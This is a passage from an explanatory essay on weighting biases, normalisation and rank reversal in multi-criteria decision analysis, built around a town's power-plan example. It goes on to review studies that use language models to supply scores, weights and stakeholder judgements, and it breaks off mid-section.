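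An index of 0.62 may still not adjust the weights enough. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer scores them only against each other, from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets 10 points for price and the most expensive, an Accord, gets none. The Cavalier wins by 7 to 3, although the Accord is better in every other respect and costs only $200 more. Adjusting the weights fully to the narrow price range would put the Accord ahead by 8.2 to 1.8. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

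Something similar happens in real decisions. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a wind-farm study in which a stakeholder weighted one extra point of public acceptance, on a scale of 1 to 10, seven times as heavily as a €117m difference in investment costs. Taken literally, these weights imply that the stakeholder would pay about €800m for that point.

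Monat recommends fixing each range in advance, as the town did, and then asking people directly how important each criterion is. He thinks that swing weighting on top of fixed ranges would count the range twice. Fixing the ranges is sound, but asking directly about importance is not, because residents have to consider how wide each range is even when it is fixed in advance. If the town had set its wetland range at 0 to 100 hectares instead of 0 to 50, each hectare would earn half as many points, and with equal weights its implied price would fall from €0.4m a year to €0.2m.

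Defenders of direct ratings can argue that people already have a sensible range in mind when they call something important. This would explain why five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, cited by Monat, showed no response to the range. The exception used arbitrary scales that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. But an analyst still can't turn a resident's rating into an exchange rate without knowing which range the resident has in mind.

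### Splitting a criterion

Describing a concern in more detail also changes its weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six criteria. The participants were 256 business students in Aachen evaluating future jobs, according to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). An objective got significantly more total weight when it was described in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options.

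Splitting a criterion in two could decide which plan wins in the town. Suppose an analyst replaces outage hours with winter outages and summer outages, and each plan keeps its old outage score on both. If residents weight all five criteria equally, outages will count for 0.4 of the total instead of 0.25. B then beats A by 68 to 62, although A won by 67.5 to 65 before the split.

Training helps some people avoid giving a criterion more total weight because it has more sub-criteria. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested training with university students and local residents in a real case about regulating a lake and river. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. The students' success may not mean much, since Marttunen and colleagues report that some of them treated the task as a calculation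 exercise aimed at minimising the bias.

An experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing a criterion could raise or lower its weight. The order of the questions may partly explain this. If residents weight every criterion at once, a concern with more criteria gets more total weight. If they first weight the broad dimensions and then divide each dimension's weight among its criteria, each criterion in a dimension with many criteria gets less.

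Marttunen and colleagues looked for this second pattern in 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions. In 71% of the 103 sets they could test, criteria in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the 103, the two branches had roughly equal total weights, however many criteria each contained. It is unlikely that the people involved really valued the branches equally in so many cases.

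Environmental objectives in these studies had an average weight of 0.38, against 0.22 for economic ones. The weights alone don't show why. Participants may have valued the environment more, but Marttunen and colleagues point out that few of them would have had to pay for the projects. Small differences in cost between the options could also justify a low economic weight.

### Drifting towards equal weights

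A third possible bias is the tendency to give all criteria similar weights. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five weighting methods on 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. The bias was stronger in swing weighting and two other methods that assign points than in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) and the best-worst method, which compares every criterion with the most and the least important one. Grouping the criteria under headings reduced the bias in all five methods.

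Marttunen and colleagues found no such drift in practice. In 96 sets of weights for the main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. This doesn't quite contradict the experiment. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little. Someone whose considered weights would be 0.6 and 0.05 could therefore stop at 0.43 and 0.15, and the drift would not be visible in the result. Nearly all the real cases also grouped their criteria, which Rezaei and colleagues found to reduce the drift.

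Group averages are poor evidence of a drift towards equal weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages tend towards equal weights even when individuals' weights don't. If half the residents give wetland a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3, and the other half do the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, although nobody chose equal weights.

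The response scale sometimes limits how unequal the weights can be. The strongest judgement AHP allows is 9 to 1, so if one of four criteria is rated as far above the other three as possible, its weight is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. With ten criteria the maximum is 0.5, so a resident who cares about almost nothing except the marsh can't give it more than half the weight.

### What better questions repair

Swing weighting accounts for the ranges of the criteria much better than direct ratings do, but Rezaei and colleagues' results suggest that it is more prone than AHP to giving criteria equal weights. AHP usually omits the ranges. Weights from trade-off questions respond best to the range, but they depend on which criterion the analyst uses as the reference. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people weight three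 features of an apartment. The weights changed significantly depending on whether the questions compared the other features with the most important one or the least important one. Using both as references reduced the bias.

Shi and Knox teach an AI system people's priorities through choices between whole outcomes, but such choices can misrepresent those priorities. The simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) include respondents who answer lexicographically, letting their top priority decide. A system that infers weights from their answers tends to give that priority too much weight. For example, a resident who always picks the plan with fewer outages to keep the questions simple would appear to care about little else.

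In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, Anderson and Clemen first give people a set of values to apply in unrelated tasks, so that they learn how the method works before using it to state their own preferences. After similar practice, the town could ask for the same weights in two ways and compare the results. If cost gets a weight of 0.2 one way and 0.25 the other, the difference may not affect the choice of plan, but if it does, it would be worth asking about cost more carefully.

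### Scoring the plans against each other

Even accurate weights can give the wrong result if an analyst changes the scores they apply to. The town fixed its ranges before it saw any plans. Many analysts instead use *normalisation* rules that depend on the options, such as giving 0 to the worst result among them and 100 to the best.

Suppose the planner removes D, because A dominates it, and scores the other three this way. A has the most outages, so it gets 0 for them, while B gets 100 and C, with 6 hours, gets 75. With equal weights, B wins easily, but A wins if the planner leaves D in the table.

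| Range used for scoring | A | B | C | Value of one less outage hour, per year | Value of one hectare, per year | Value of one percentage point of cover, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | **67.5** | 65 | 62.5 | €1m | €0.4m | €0.4m |
| Worst to best among A, B and C | 53.1 | **70** | 43.8 | €1.25m | €0.25m | €0.5m |
| Worst to best among all four | **76** | 70 | 60.8 | €0.63m | €0.25m | €0.22m |

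The changes come from the exchange rates between criteria, which nobody chose. Among A, B and C, wetland losses differ by up to 40 hectares and costs by up to €10m, so a hectare counts as a fortieth of its range and €1m as a tenth. This makes a hectare worth €0.25m instead of €0.4m, which helps B, the plan that destroys the most marsh. Adding D, with its 20 hours of outages, doubles the range for outages and halves the price of an hour. That hurts B, whose main advantage over A is fewer outages.

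*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* notes that when the weights stay the same, the ranking depends on the scoring scales. Adjusting the weights to match the scales removes this dependence. To keep the original trade-offs between criteria when only A, B and C are compared, the town would need weights of about 0.19 for outages, 0.38 for wetland, 0.19 for cover and 0.24 for cost. A then scores 61.9, B 57.1 and C 52.4, which is the original order.

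But residents asked for new weights may again adjust them too little. They would have to move each weight 78% of the way from 0.25 to its new value before A overtook B. In Monat's car example, an index of 0.62 moves the weight on price only 37% of the way. Setting the ranges in advance and keeping them fixed is more reliable than asking residents for new weights whenever the list of plans changes.

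One of the many other normalisation rules gives each plan the ratio between its result and the best one, so A, with 12 hours of outages against B's 4, gets 33. With equal weights, this puts C first with 78.6, ahead of B with 75.7 and A with 66.9. So with the same facts and equal weights, any of the three plans can win, depending on the rule. Another common step turns "less is better" into "more is better" by dividing 1 by each result. If the planner did this before scoring A, B and C from worst to best, C's 6 hours of outages would earn 50 points instead of 75.

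Cabral and Schachner (2025), in *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach*, cite a survey that found 31 normalisation methods in use, and studies in which the choice between them affected 20% to 40% of final rankings. They ranked nine cryptocurrencies using three normalisation rules, each with a weighted sum and with TOPSIS, which measures distances from an ideal and a worst option. The six rankings were similar overall, with correlations between 0.85 and 1, but Binance Coin came first in the two that used worst-to-best scoring and Bitcoin came first in the other four. The choice of normalisation rule would therefore matter to an investor who wanted to buy only one.

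### Rank reversal

Adding D to the table makes A and B change places, although neither plan has changed and nobody would choose D. This is a *rank reversal*, and it means that whoever draws up the list can influence which plan wins without changing the weights. An AI planner that generates thousands of designs could do this by accident if it left a few bad ones in the table. In the town's case, the result even depends on whether the software removes dominated plans before or after it calculates the scores.

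Reversals caused a long dispute over AHP. The original form gives each criterion one point, which the options share in proportion to the panel's judgements. Suppose a panel considers only outages and wetland and weights them equally. It judges B four times as good as A on outages, and A three times as good as B on wetland. B gets 0.8 points for outages and 0.25 for wetland, so it wins with an average of 0.525 against A's 0.475.

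Now a second firm offers an exact copy of B. B, its copy and A share the outage point in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1 and the wetland point in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3. B and its copy each average 0.322 and A averages 0.356, so A wins. B's average dropped because most of its score came from the outage point, which it now splits equally with its copy after A's share.

Belton and Gear raised this kind of objection in 1983. Thomas Saaty, who created AHP, and other defenders replied that a copy can be a good reason to change one's mind, because people may value something less when it is no longer unique. A guest might like a hat less after seeing three others like it at the party. That is reasonable for hats, but the town will build only one plan, and B's outages don't depend on how many firms offered to build it. If uniqueness did matter, the town could add it as a criterion.

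Belton and Gear's remedy was to give the best option on each criterion a full point and the others a proportion of it. B then scores 0.67 and A 0.63, with or without the copy. Later versions of AHP offer this as an alternative. Like the ratio rule above, it protects the ranking against copies and dominated plans, which can't improve on the best result, but not against a new plan that beats the best result on one criterion. Under the ratio rule, a fifth plan that destroyed only 1 hectare would cut C's wetland score from 100 to 20 and put B ahead of C, even if the new plan was too expensive to consider.

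Researchers still disagree about how much reversals matter. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) describes three positions. Wang and Triantaphyllou regard reversals as faults that a reliable method should not have. Figueira and Roy reply that there is no true ranking to discover, so a reversal may only show that the information leaves some comparisons poorly determined. Yang avoids the argument by defining stability formally and proving that certain methods have it.

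Figueira and Roy's reply works for a method that leaves close pairs unranked. It works less well for a method that ranks A first by six points when B would have come first by 17 without D. An analyst who thinks the information is insufficient to rank the two plans should report that.

Cabral and colleagues also measured how common such problems are. They reproduced 27 worked examples of 20 published methods, mostly examples that the methods' inventors had used to present their methods, and ran three tests. In the first, they made each losing option slightly worse and checked whether the winner stayed first. It did in 26 examples. In the second, they ranked the options two at a time and found cycles in four examples. An example passed the third test only if it had no cycles and its combined pairwise results matched the original ranking, and 13 examples failed.

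The town's plans show how the third test can fail. If the planner scores only two plans on a scale from worst to best, the better one on each criterion gets 100 and the other gets 0, whatever the gap. With equal weights, a plan's total then depends only on the number of criteria on which it is better. A ties with B and with C, but B beats C by 75 to 25. These results can't match the ranking of all three plans together, in which the size of the gaps counts.

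A stable winner doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. In a separate test on cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin stayed first no matter how Cabral and colleagues worsened the others. But the three currencies just below it formed a cycle, in which Binance Coin beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ethereum and Ethereum beat Binance Coin. Someone who only wanted the winner could ignore this cycle, but a hospital ranking patients for several organs would also need to know who comes after the first patient.

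### Choosing between methods

Different methods can produce different rankings from the same scores and weights. The next table uses equal weights and the town's original scores for A, B and C, except that the PROMETHEE result comes from the earlier comparison, which included D.

| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, B, C |
| Scores multiplied together | A, C, B |
| TOPSIS | A, C, B |
| PROMETHEE II | B, A, C |
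| Three points for the best result, two for the middle, one for the worst | B, A, C |

These differences partly reflect values. Multiplication and TOPSIS put B last because they penalise its score of 10 on wetland more heavily than a sum does. PROMETHEE treats every lead above 20 hectares alike, so it penalises B less. A resident who thinks one very bad result should count heavily has a reason to prefer TOPSIS to PROMETHEE. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (2018) lists the properties of different methods so that an analyst can match one to the decision in this way. But few residents would have a view on whether to square distances, as TOPSIS does, so the match will rarely be exact.

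Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) rank ten AI models for diagnosis, as a hospital might when choosing one, by accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They use five methods: a weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and VIKOR, which looks for a compromise close to the ideal. They apply each method with four sets of weights for different medical settings, which gives 20 rankings. The design is useful because varying the weights and the method separately shows whether a new winner results from different priorities or from the procedure. If a hospital found that changing the method affected the ranking more than changing the weights, it would learn little from arguing about whether accuracy deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.5.

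Other comparisons differ in how much the method changes the ranking. *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) applies eight methods that combine results into a total, and the order of the options below the top varies between them. *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods* (2025) ranks banks with four methods and compares the results with CAMELS, an established rating system for banks. Two of the methods, MOORA and RAM, agree very poorly with CAMELS, which the paper attributes to how they normalise the data. The other two don't normalise. One of them, FUCA, replaces results with ranks, which avoids the problem but discards the size of the gaps between results. Poor agreement with CAMELS doesn't make a ranking wrong unless CAMELS weighs the criteria as the user would.

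Software has made it easy to try many methods. Pereira, Basilio and Santos (2024), in *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model*, present a free library of 70, connected to ChatGPT so that users can discuss how the results differ. They warn that ChatGPT's answers can mislead people who don't know the field. Seventy methods and 31 normalisation rules would make over 2,000 pairs, although many would be incompatible. An analyst who wanted plan C to win could probably find a respectable method that put it first, as the ratio rule did. Readers can rule this out only if the analyst chose the method before seeing the results.

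Using a ranking method to choose among ranking methods doesn't help either. Triantaphyllou and Mann tried this in 1989 with four methods, and each ranked a method other than itself first.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining voters' rankings into a single ranking. It applies equally to criteria, since each criterion also puts the options in order. Suppose there are at least three options, and the method may use only these orders. Arrow's conditions are then:

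- *Unrestricted domain*: the method produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the orders on the separate criteria.
- *Pareto*: an option that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two options depends only on how they compare with each other on each criterion.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion decides every comparison in which it favours one of the options.

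Arrow proved that no method can meet all four conditions, so each familiar method violates at least one. Counting the criteria on which one option beats another can produce cycles, which violates the first. Lexical priority makes the top criterion a dictator. Giving points for rank violates independence. For example, B beats A by 9 points to 8 when there are three plans, but they tie at 12 when D is added and first place earns four points.

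The town is making a single decision with one performance table, so it arguably doesn't need a method that works for every possible table. This argument doesn't hold for an AI system that applies the same rule to thousands of cases, because its designers can't know which tables will come up.

The other way to avoid Arrow's conclusion is to use more than the order of the results. The method must compare a gap on one criterion with a gap on another, because the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring gaps within each criterion isn't enough. The town's fixed ranges and weights allow this comparison. A's total depends only on A's own results, so adding D can't change how A compares with B. No single criterion always decides the ranking, and every set of results gets one. The weighted sum meets these conditions only because residents have supplied exchange rates between the criteria.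 Scoring each criterion from the worst listed plan to the best also produces comparable numbers, but the exchange rates then depend on which plans are listed, so independence fails again.

### When the residents disagree

Exchange rates determine the ranking for one person, or for a town that agrees on them. But suppose three equal groups of residents each use a different one of the three earlier sets of weights, and so rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Majority voting then produces the same cycle as before, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The same cycle occurs with unequal groups, as long as each contains less than half the residents.

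The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the council first puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three plans chosen, provided everyone votes for the plan they prefer in each round.

Averaging the groups' totals would end the circle and rank C first. But this assumes that a point means the same to each group, which is harder to defend than one person's comparison of a hectare with an hour. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the second group claimed to care only about outages, its totals would become 40 for A, 80 for B and 70 for C, and B would have the highest average.

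### Testing a ranking

*Sensitivity analysis* shows how far an input can change before the ranking does. Suppose the town starts with equal weights, then raises the weight on outages and reduces the other three in proportion. B overtakes A once the weight on outages passes 0.29. That is very close to the starting weight of 0.25, so A's lead depends on more precision than any weighting method offers.

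Changing one weight at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. If the weights on outages and wetland rise together, C comes first once each exceeds 0.3. Raising the weight on outages alone never puts C first, and raising the weight on wetland alone does so only above 0.5, so testing them separately makes C look like an unlikely winner.

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* deals with this by drawing thousands of sets of weights at random and counting how often each plan comes first. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, B comes first in about 44% of draws, A in 34%, C in 22% and D in none. Although B wins most often, A wins under equal weights, which are the average of all these sets. Neither result makes a plan the right choice.

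The percentages also depend on which weights the analyst allows. If no criterion may have a weight below 0.15, A comes first in about 51% of draws, B in 40% and C in 9%. An analyst could call either set of draws neutral. Splitting a criterion in two still increases its total weight on average when the weights are random. If the town divided outages into two criteria, the draws would on average give outages 0.4 of the total weight instead of 0.25.

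Letting people's answers limit the weights seems better. In the invasive-species study in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), experts compare possible outcomes and can answer with a range. As with Shi and Knox's questions, each answer rules out some weights. If several plans can still rank first under the remaining weights, more random draws won't help choose between them, but another question to residents might.

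Analysts can also vary the normalisation and the method, as Cabral and Schachner did. Counting the results as votes would be a mistake, because near-copies of a method can distort the count just as a copy of plan B distorts AHP. Bitcoin came first in four of their six rankings, but all four used two normalisation rules that gave identical rankings with a weighted sum and nearly identical ones with TOPSIS. Dropping one rule would leave Bitcoin and Binance Coin with two wins each.

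None of these tests can find a criterion that nobody included or an error that affects every run. If the ecologists have underestimated the damage to the marsh by half, B may look robust under every method and still be a bad choice.

### Settling the question for one decision

The town can remove several sources of disagreement by fixing and publishing the criteria, ranges and method before it sees any plans. It can then test the planner by adding a copy of a plan, adding a dominated plan, and splitting a criterion into parts that share its weight. If the original plans change order in any of these tests, the town should correct the procedure.

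The council should take any remaining disagreements back to residents as concrete choices, without scores or weights. For A and B, it would ask whether eight fewer hours of outages in the worst-served district and 15 percentage points more cover during a fault are worth another 35 hectares of marsh and €2m a year. It could present this to some residents as a move from A to B and to others as a move from B to A, and describe outages briefly to some and in detail to others. If most people choose B in every version, the council has good evidence that residents prefer B, even if the weighted total favours A.

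If the answers depend on the wording, residents may not have settled preferences to measure, and they may need more time or information. If each group gives consistent answers but the groups disagree, better weighting questions won't resolve the disagreement. The council then has to choose a fair rule for deciding between the groups, and it should do so before anyone knows which plan the rule would favour.

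## Whether language models can supply scores and weights

Asking residents several versions of the same question takes time and tires them. A language model can answer thousands of versions, so researchers now use models to produce judgements that analysts used to collect from people. A model can fill in the performance table, supply the weights, or compare finished plans in the residents' place. Mistakes in the table are at least partly mistakes of fact, which an ecologist or an engineer can catch, but it is harder to say what would make a model's weights correct.

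### Filling in the performance table

In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to score 13 local climate policies on 11 criteria. Two criteria covered climate mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (coping with a warmer climate). The other nine covered quality of life, including health, convenience and aesthetics. Each question described one policy and one criterion and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers then ranked the policies with TOPSIS, giving every criterion the same weight.

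For comparison, members of their lab, mostly students, read about 21 policies and scored them from 0 to 5 on the nine quality-of-life criteria. They could discuss their scores and revise them. Eleven policies appear in both exercises. This table compares their TOPSIS ranks on quality of life alone:

| Policy | GPT-4 | Lab members |
|---|---|---|
| Streets designed for all users | 1 | 1 |
| Safe streets programmes | 2 | 2 |
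| Electric cars, e-bikes and scooters | 3 | 3 |
| Nature-based solutions | 4 | 4 |
| Energy efficiency in buildings | 5 | 9 |
| Resilience hubs | 6 | 8 |
| Green roofs | 7 | 7 |
| Electric municipal vehicles | 8 | 11 |
| Congestion charges | 9 | 10 |
| Electric cooking at home | 10 | 6 |
| Food rescue | 11 | 5 |

The top four match exactly, which two random rankings would do about once in 7,900 tries. The agreement disappears among the other seven. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is 0.63 for all eleven policies but −0.46 for those seven. (The lab's ranks come from a longer list, which can shift TOPSIS results a little.) Bina and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can provide a credible starting point for deliberation. That seems fair for identifying the strongest policies, but GPT-4's ranking would be little help to a council deciding which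 programme to cut.

Some of GPT-4's individual scores look too generous. It gave energy efficiency in buildings 7 out of 10 for access to places such as shops and schools, while the lab members gave it 0 out of 5. Insulating a house doesn't make those places easier to reach. GPT-4 also gave the policy 8 out of 10 for aesthetics, compared with the lab's 1 out of 5. This may be a halo effect, in which a policy with a good reputation scores well on criteria it barely affects.

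Another problem is that the questions didn't define what a 1 or a 10 meant. GPT-4 rated a ban on petrol leaf blowers 4 to 5 for mitigation and 6 for adaptation, although its explanation described the ban as mainly a mitigation policy. When rating mitigation, it compared the ban with measures such as renewable energy and reserved 10 for a transformative effect, but it made no such comparison when rating adaptation. Adding the two ratings treats a point as the same amount of good on both scales, and the questions did not ensure that it was. The town avoids this problem by defining the ends of each scale in advance.

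The equal weights also influenced the ranking. Nine of the 11 criteria concerned quality of life, so it got 82% of the total weight. Electric municipal vehicles ranked second on the two climate criteria alone but seventh overall.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, which would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about schools. The human comparison would still be weak, because Bina and colleagues' lab members were neither technical experts nor representatives of the public. Bina and colleagues say that experts should assess technical matters such as costs and emissions, and that assessing effects on well-being may require consulting representatives of the public. A better test of factual scores would use projects finished after the model's training ended, since their costs and effects would be on record but absent from the training data.

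### Stating the weights

Han and colleagues tested whether models can carry out the whole analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights from pairwise comparisons of criteria. They used legal questions with known answers, such as whether a contract falls under commercial or common law. The models chose their own criteria, weighted them, scored the possible answers and picked the one with the highest total. This table gives the percentage of 60 questions that each model answered correctly:

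| How the model decided | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AHP | 73.3 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| All AHP steps in one prompt | 78.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| AHP in three turns | 70.0 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| AHP with a fixed team of agents | 61.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| AHP with a team the system assembles | **81.7** | 65.0 | – | – |

AHP lowered the accuracy of the three small open models every time. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in two of four versions, but the largest gain was five more correct answers out of 60, which could be luck.

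The researchers also used another language model to judge which method's criteria came closest to those of the law students. For GPT-4o-mini, the three-turn version won 40 of 75 comparisons and the single prompt won only 13, yet the single prompt gave more correct answers. A model can therefore list criteria similar to a person's and still give wrong answers, so a council shouldn't trust a model's weights just because its criteria sound sensible.

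More capable models may benefit from structured evaluation. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, had models judge which of two answers to a question was better, using 620 pairs with a known correct choice. The models scored each answer directly, weighted several criteria by AHP, or combined the results of both methods. With scores from 1 to 10, the combined method raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 69.8% to 77.6%. The strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, reached 87.4% by scoring directly, and no structured method beat that on the same scale.

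These results seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, in which the weakest models lost the most. One explanation is that AHP helps models of middling ability, which can follow its steps but don't yet judge well without them. Another is that He and colleagues used software to calculate the weights and correct inconsistent comparisons, so the models had less arithmetic to get wrong.

Both studies used questions with correct answers, but the town has no correct answer to check a model's estimate of what a hectare of marsh is worth. Accuracy on contracts or mathematics is therefore only indirect evidence that a model could weigh wetland against outages.

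Documents might supply some of the missing evidence about priorities. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds an AHP model from about 20 expert documents. The system groups paragraphs with similar meanings, and a language model turns each group into a named criterion. Several copies of the language model then compare the criteria in pairs, and the system averages their answers. Another copy, the "leader", can impose rules, for example that safety must count at least three times as much as cost. An optimisation program then finds the weights that obey the leader's rules and are closest to the average.

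A single rule from the leader, which is a language model, can decide the outcome. Suppose the panel considers the town's four criteria equally important, which would put plan A first. The leader then requires outages to count at least three times as much as cost. The weights closest to equal that satisfy this rule are about 0.40 for outages, 0.23 each for wetland and cover, and 0.13 for cost. With these weights, B and C score about 66 each and A about 61, so A falls from first place to last.

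With GPT-5.2, the system ranked 20 films, hotels or beers in each of six tests. In five of them, its top five matched known quality levels better than those chosen by two simpler methods. For drama films, it scored 0.854, against 0.830 and 0.777, where 1 is a perfect match. But hotel reviewers broadly agree on what makes a hotel good. The documents about a disputed power plan would mostly come from developers, campaigners and agencies, and weights based on them would partly reflect who had written the most.

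### What a passed consistency check shows

A low consistency ratio shows only that a set of comparisons are consistent with one another. Suppose one model rates cost as nine times as important as each of the other three criteria, which it rates as equal. A second model does the same for outages, and a third for wetland. All three sets of comparisons have a consistency ratio of 0, but plan A ranks first under the first set, plan B under the second and plan C under the third.

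A low consistency ratio is some evidence that a person who made each comparison separately wasn't answering at random, because random answers rarely produce one. It is much weaker evidence once software has corrected the answers. Wu and colleagues compared three models on documents about family hotels. When a single model made the comparisons without correction, 71% of the sets from the small Llama-3.1-8B met the usual limit of 0.1, compared with 89% of those from GPT-5.2. After correction by optimisation, every set from all three models met it. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the three, then had the lowest average ratio, 0.014, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.033. This part of the study measured only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the small model's weights were good.

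Repair can also erase the judgements it is meant to preserve. Suppose a model rates outages twice as important as wetland, wetland twice as important as cost, and cost twice as important as outages. The consistency ratio is about 0.43, far above the limit. With no rules from a leader, the weights closest to these answers are a third each, which brings the ratio down to 0 but reflects none of the three ratings. If a person gave these answers, the town would need to discuss them with that person again, and it should do the same with a model.

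Wu and colleagues report that repair improved accuracy. On the family hotels, the measure for the top five was 0.993 with the optimisation step and 0.977 without it. But in their main comparison, the full method got 0.974 on the same task, so its two results differ by more than the reported improvement.

He and colleagues accept ratios up to 0.15. If a set of comparisons fails, their software adjusts the worst conflicts, and if it still fails, the model starts again. The combined method then gives the AHP result this share of the final score:

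share = e^(−7 × consistency ratio)

At a ratio of 0.1 the share is about 50%, and at 0 it is 100%. Repair lowers the ratio, so it increases the influence of comparisons that originally conflicted. Calculating the share from the original ratio would avoid this. Anyone who publishes weights from a model should report the ratio before repair and how much the repair changed each comparison.

### Comparing outcomes in the stakeholders' place

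SEED-SET, the method for testing autonomous systems, needs someone to compare many pairs of outcomes. Parashar told MIT News that people tire and become inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of scenarios, so the researchers used GPT-4o instead.

In the larger of SEED-SET's two power-grid tests, a design specifies which of 20 sites get local generators and limits how much each generator can support the grid's voltage. A simulator calculates how even the voltage is, what the design costs, how well it serves neglected areas and how resilient the network is. SEED-SET uses one statistical model to predict these results and a second to learn from GPT-4o's choices how to value them. Both are Gaussian processes, which attach a measure of uncertainty to every estimate.

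The search uses that uncertainty to decide what to simulate next. It looks for the pair of designs with the highest total of three quantities:

value of a test = information about results + information about preferences + expected preference

The first two terms, the information terms, favour designs for which the models' predictions are still uncertain. The last, the preference term, favours designs that the stakeholder would probably like. When Parashar and colleagues removed either the information terms or the preference term in a test with a firefighting drone, the search found worse candidates.

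SEED-SET found up to twice as many of the best test cases as the comparison methods and covered the range of possible scenarios up to 1.25 times as well. Its two-level structure helped most on large problems. A single model that linked designs directly to preferences did fairly well on a small grid but failed on the larger one, where each design has 40 variables.

These figures measure how well the search works, not whether GPT-4o judges as a stakeholder would. The researchers set the priorities in the prompt for the grid. GPT-4o was to choose the design that served neglected areas better, or the cheaper one if the two were within 0.5 points, and to ignore fairness and resilience. The researchers then measured success with their own formula, service to neglected areas minus half the cost. They checked the formula against a tournament of GPT-4o's choices and found roughly the same trends.

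The prompt's rule and the formula can still disagree. For example, three designs might score 10.8, 10.4 and 10.0 for service and cost 3, 2 and 1. Under the rule, the second design beats the first and the third beats the second, because each is cheaper and only 0.4 worse on service. But the first beats the third, because the gap in service is 0.8. These preferences form a cycle, so no single score can represent them. The formula gives the three designs 9.3, 9.4 and 9.5, so the third ranks highest. SEED-SET's second model also assumes a single underlying score, so it would not fit a stakeholder who really thought in thresholds.

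In the drone test, the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to prefer scenarios with more chemical damage and a higher risk of fire spreading, because they wanted difficult cases. This is a sensible way to test a drone, but it doesn't show how people would weigh chemical damage against fire damage. Results barely changed when the researchers varied the wording, the randomness of the answers or the model, with average scores between 5.23 and 5.40. This stability is useful evidence that several OpenAI models apply a stated criterion in much the same way, but applying a criterion is easier than working out what an affected household wants.

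GPT-4o had more freedom when the researchers asked it to balance four groups: policymakers, utility operators, community advocates and market operators. At first, two groups listed cost as a concern. When the researchers removed it from the utility operators' list, the search moved to designs that cost much more and served neglected areas better. GPT-4o seems to have given cost more weight when more groups mentioned it, so splitting one group that cares about cost into two could increase that weight.

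The closest comparison with human data used a survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. GPT-4o was given data on 12 real travellers and then picked which of two invented travellers was more likely to fly. The travellers it picked had parties of about the right size, but their average income was 63 in the survey's units, against 42 for real air travellers, and their average waiting time was 87, against 47. Parashar and colleagues attribute these gaps to their simulator. The test compared averages and did not measure how well GPT-4o could predict an individual's choice. According to MIT News, the researchers would still need a user study to find out whether the scenarios help with real decisions.

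### Panels with no people on them

One model can also simulate every participant in a meeting. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to choose a path for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Five simulated experts first chose 15 factors, such as policy stringency and the role of hydrogen, and judged how each affects the others. A computer then generated 10,000 possible pathways from these judgements. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, trade unions, households and nature, compared four of them.

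The stakeholders agreed on a score from 1 to 5 for each pathway on each criterion, and each proposed its own weights. The ranking averages their weighted totals:

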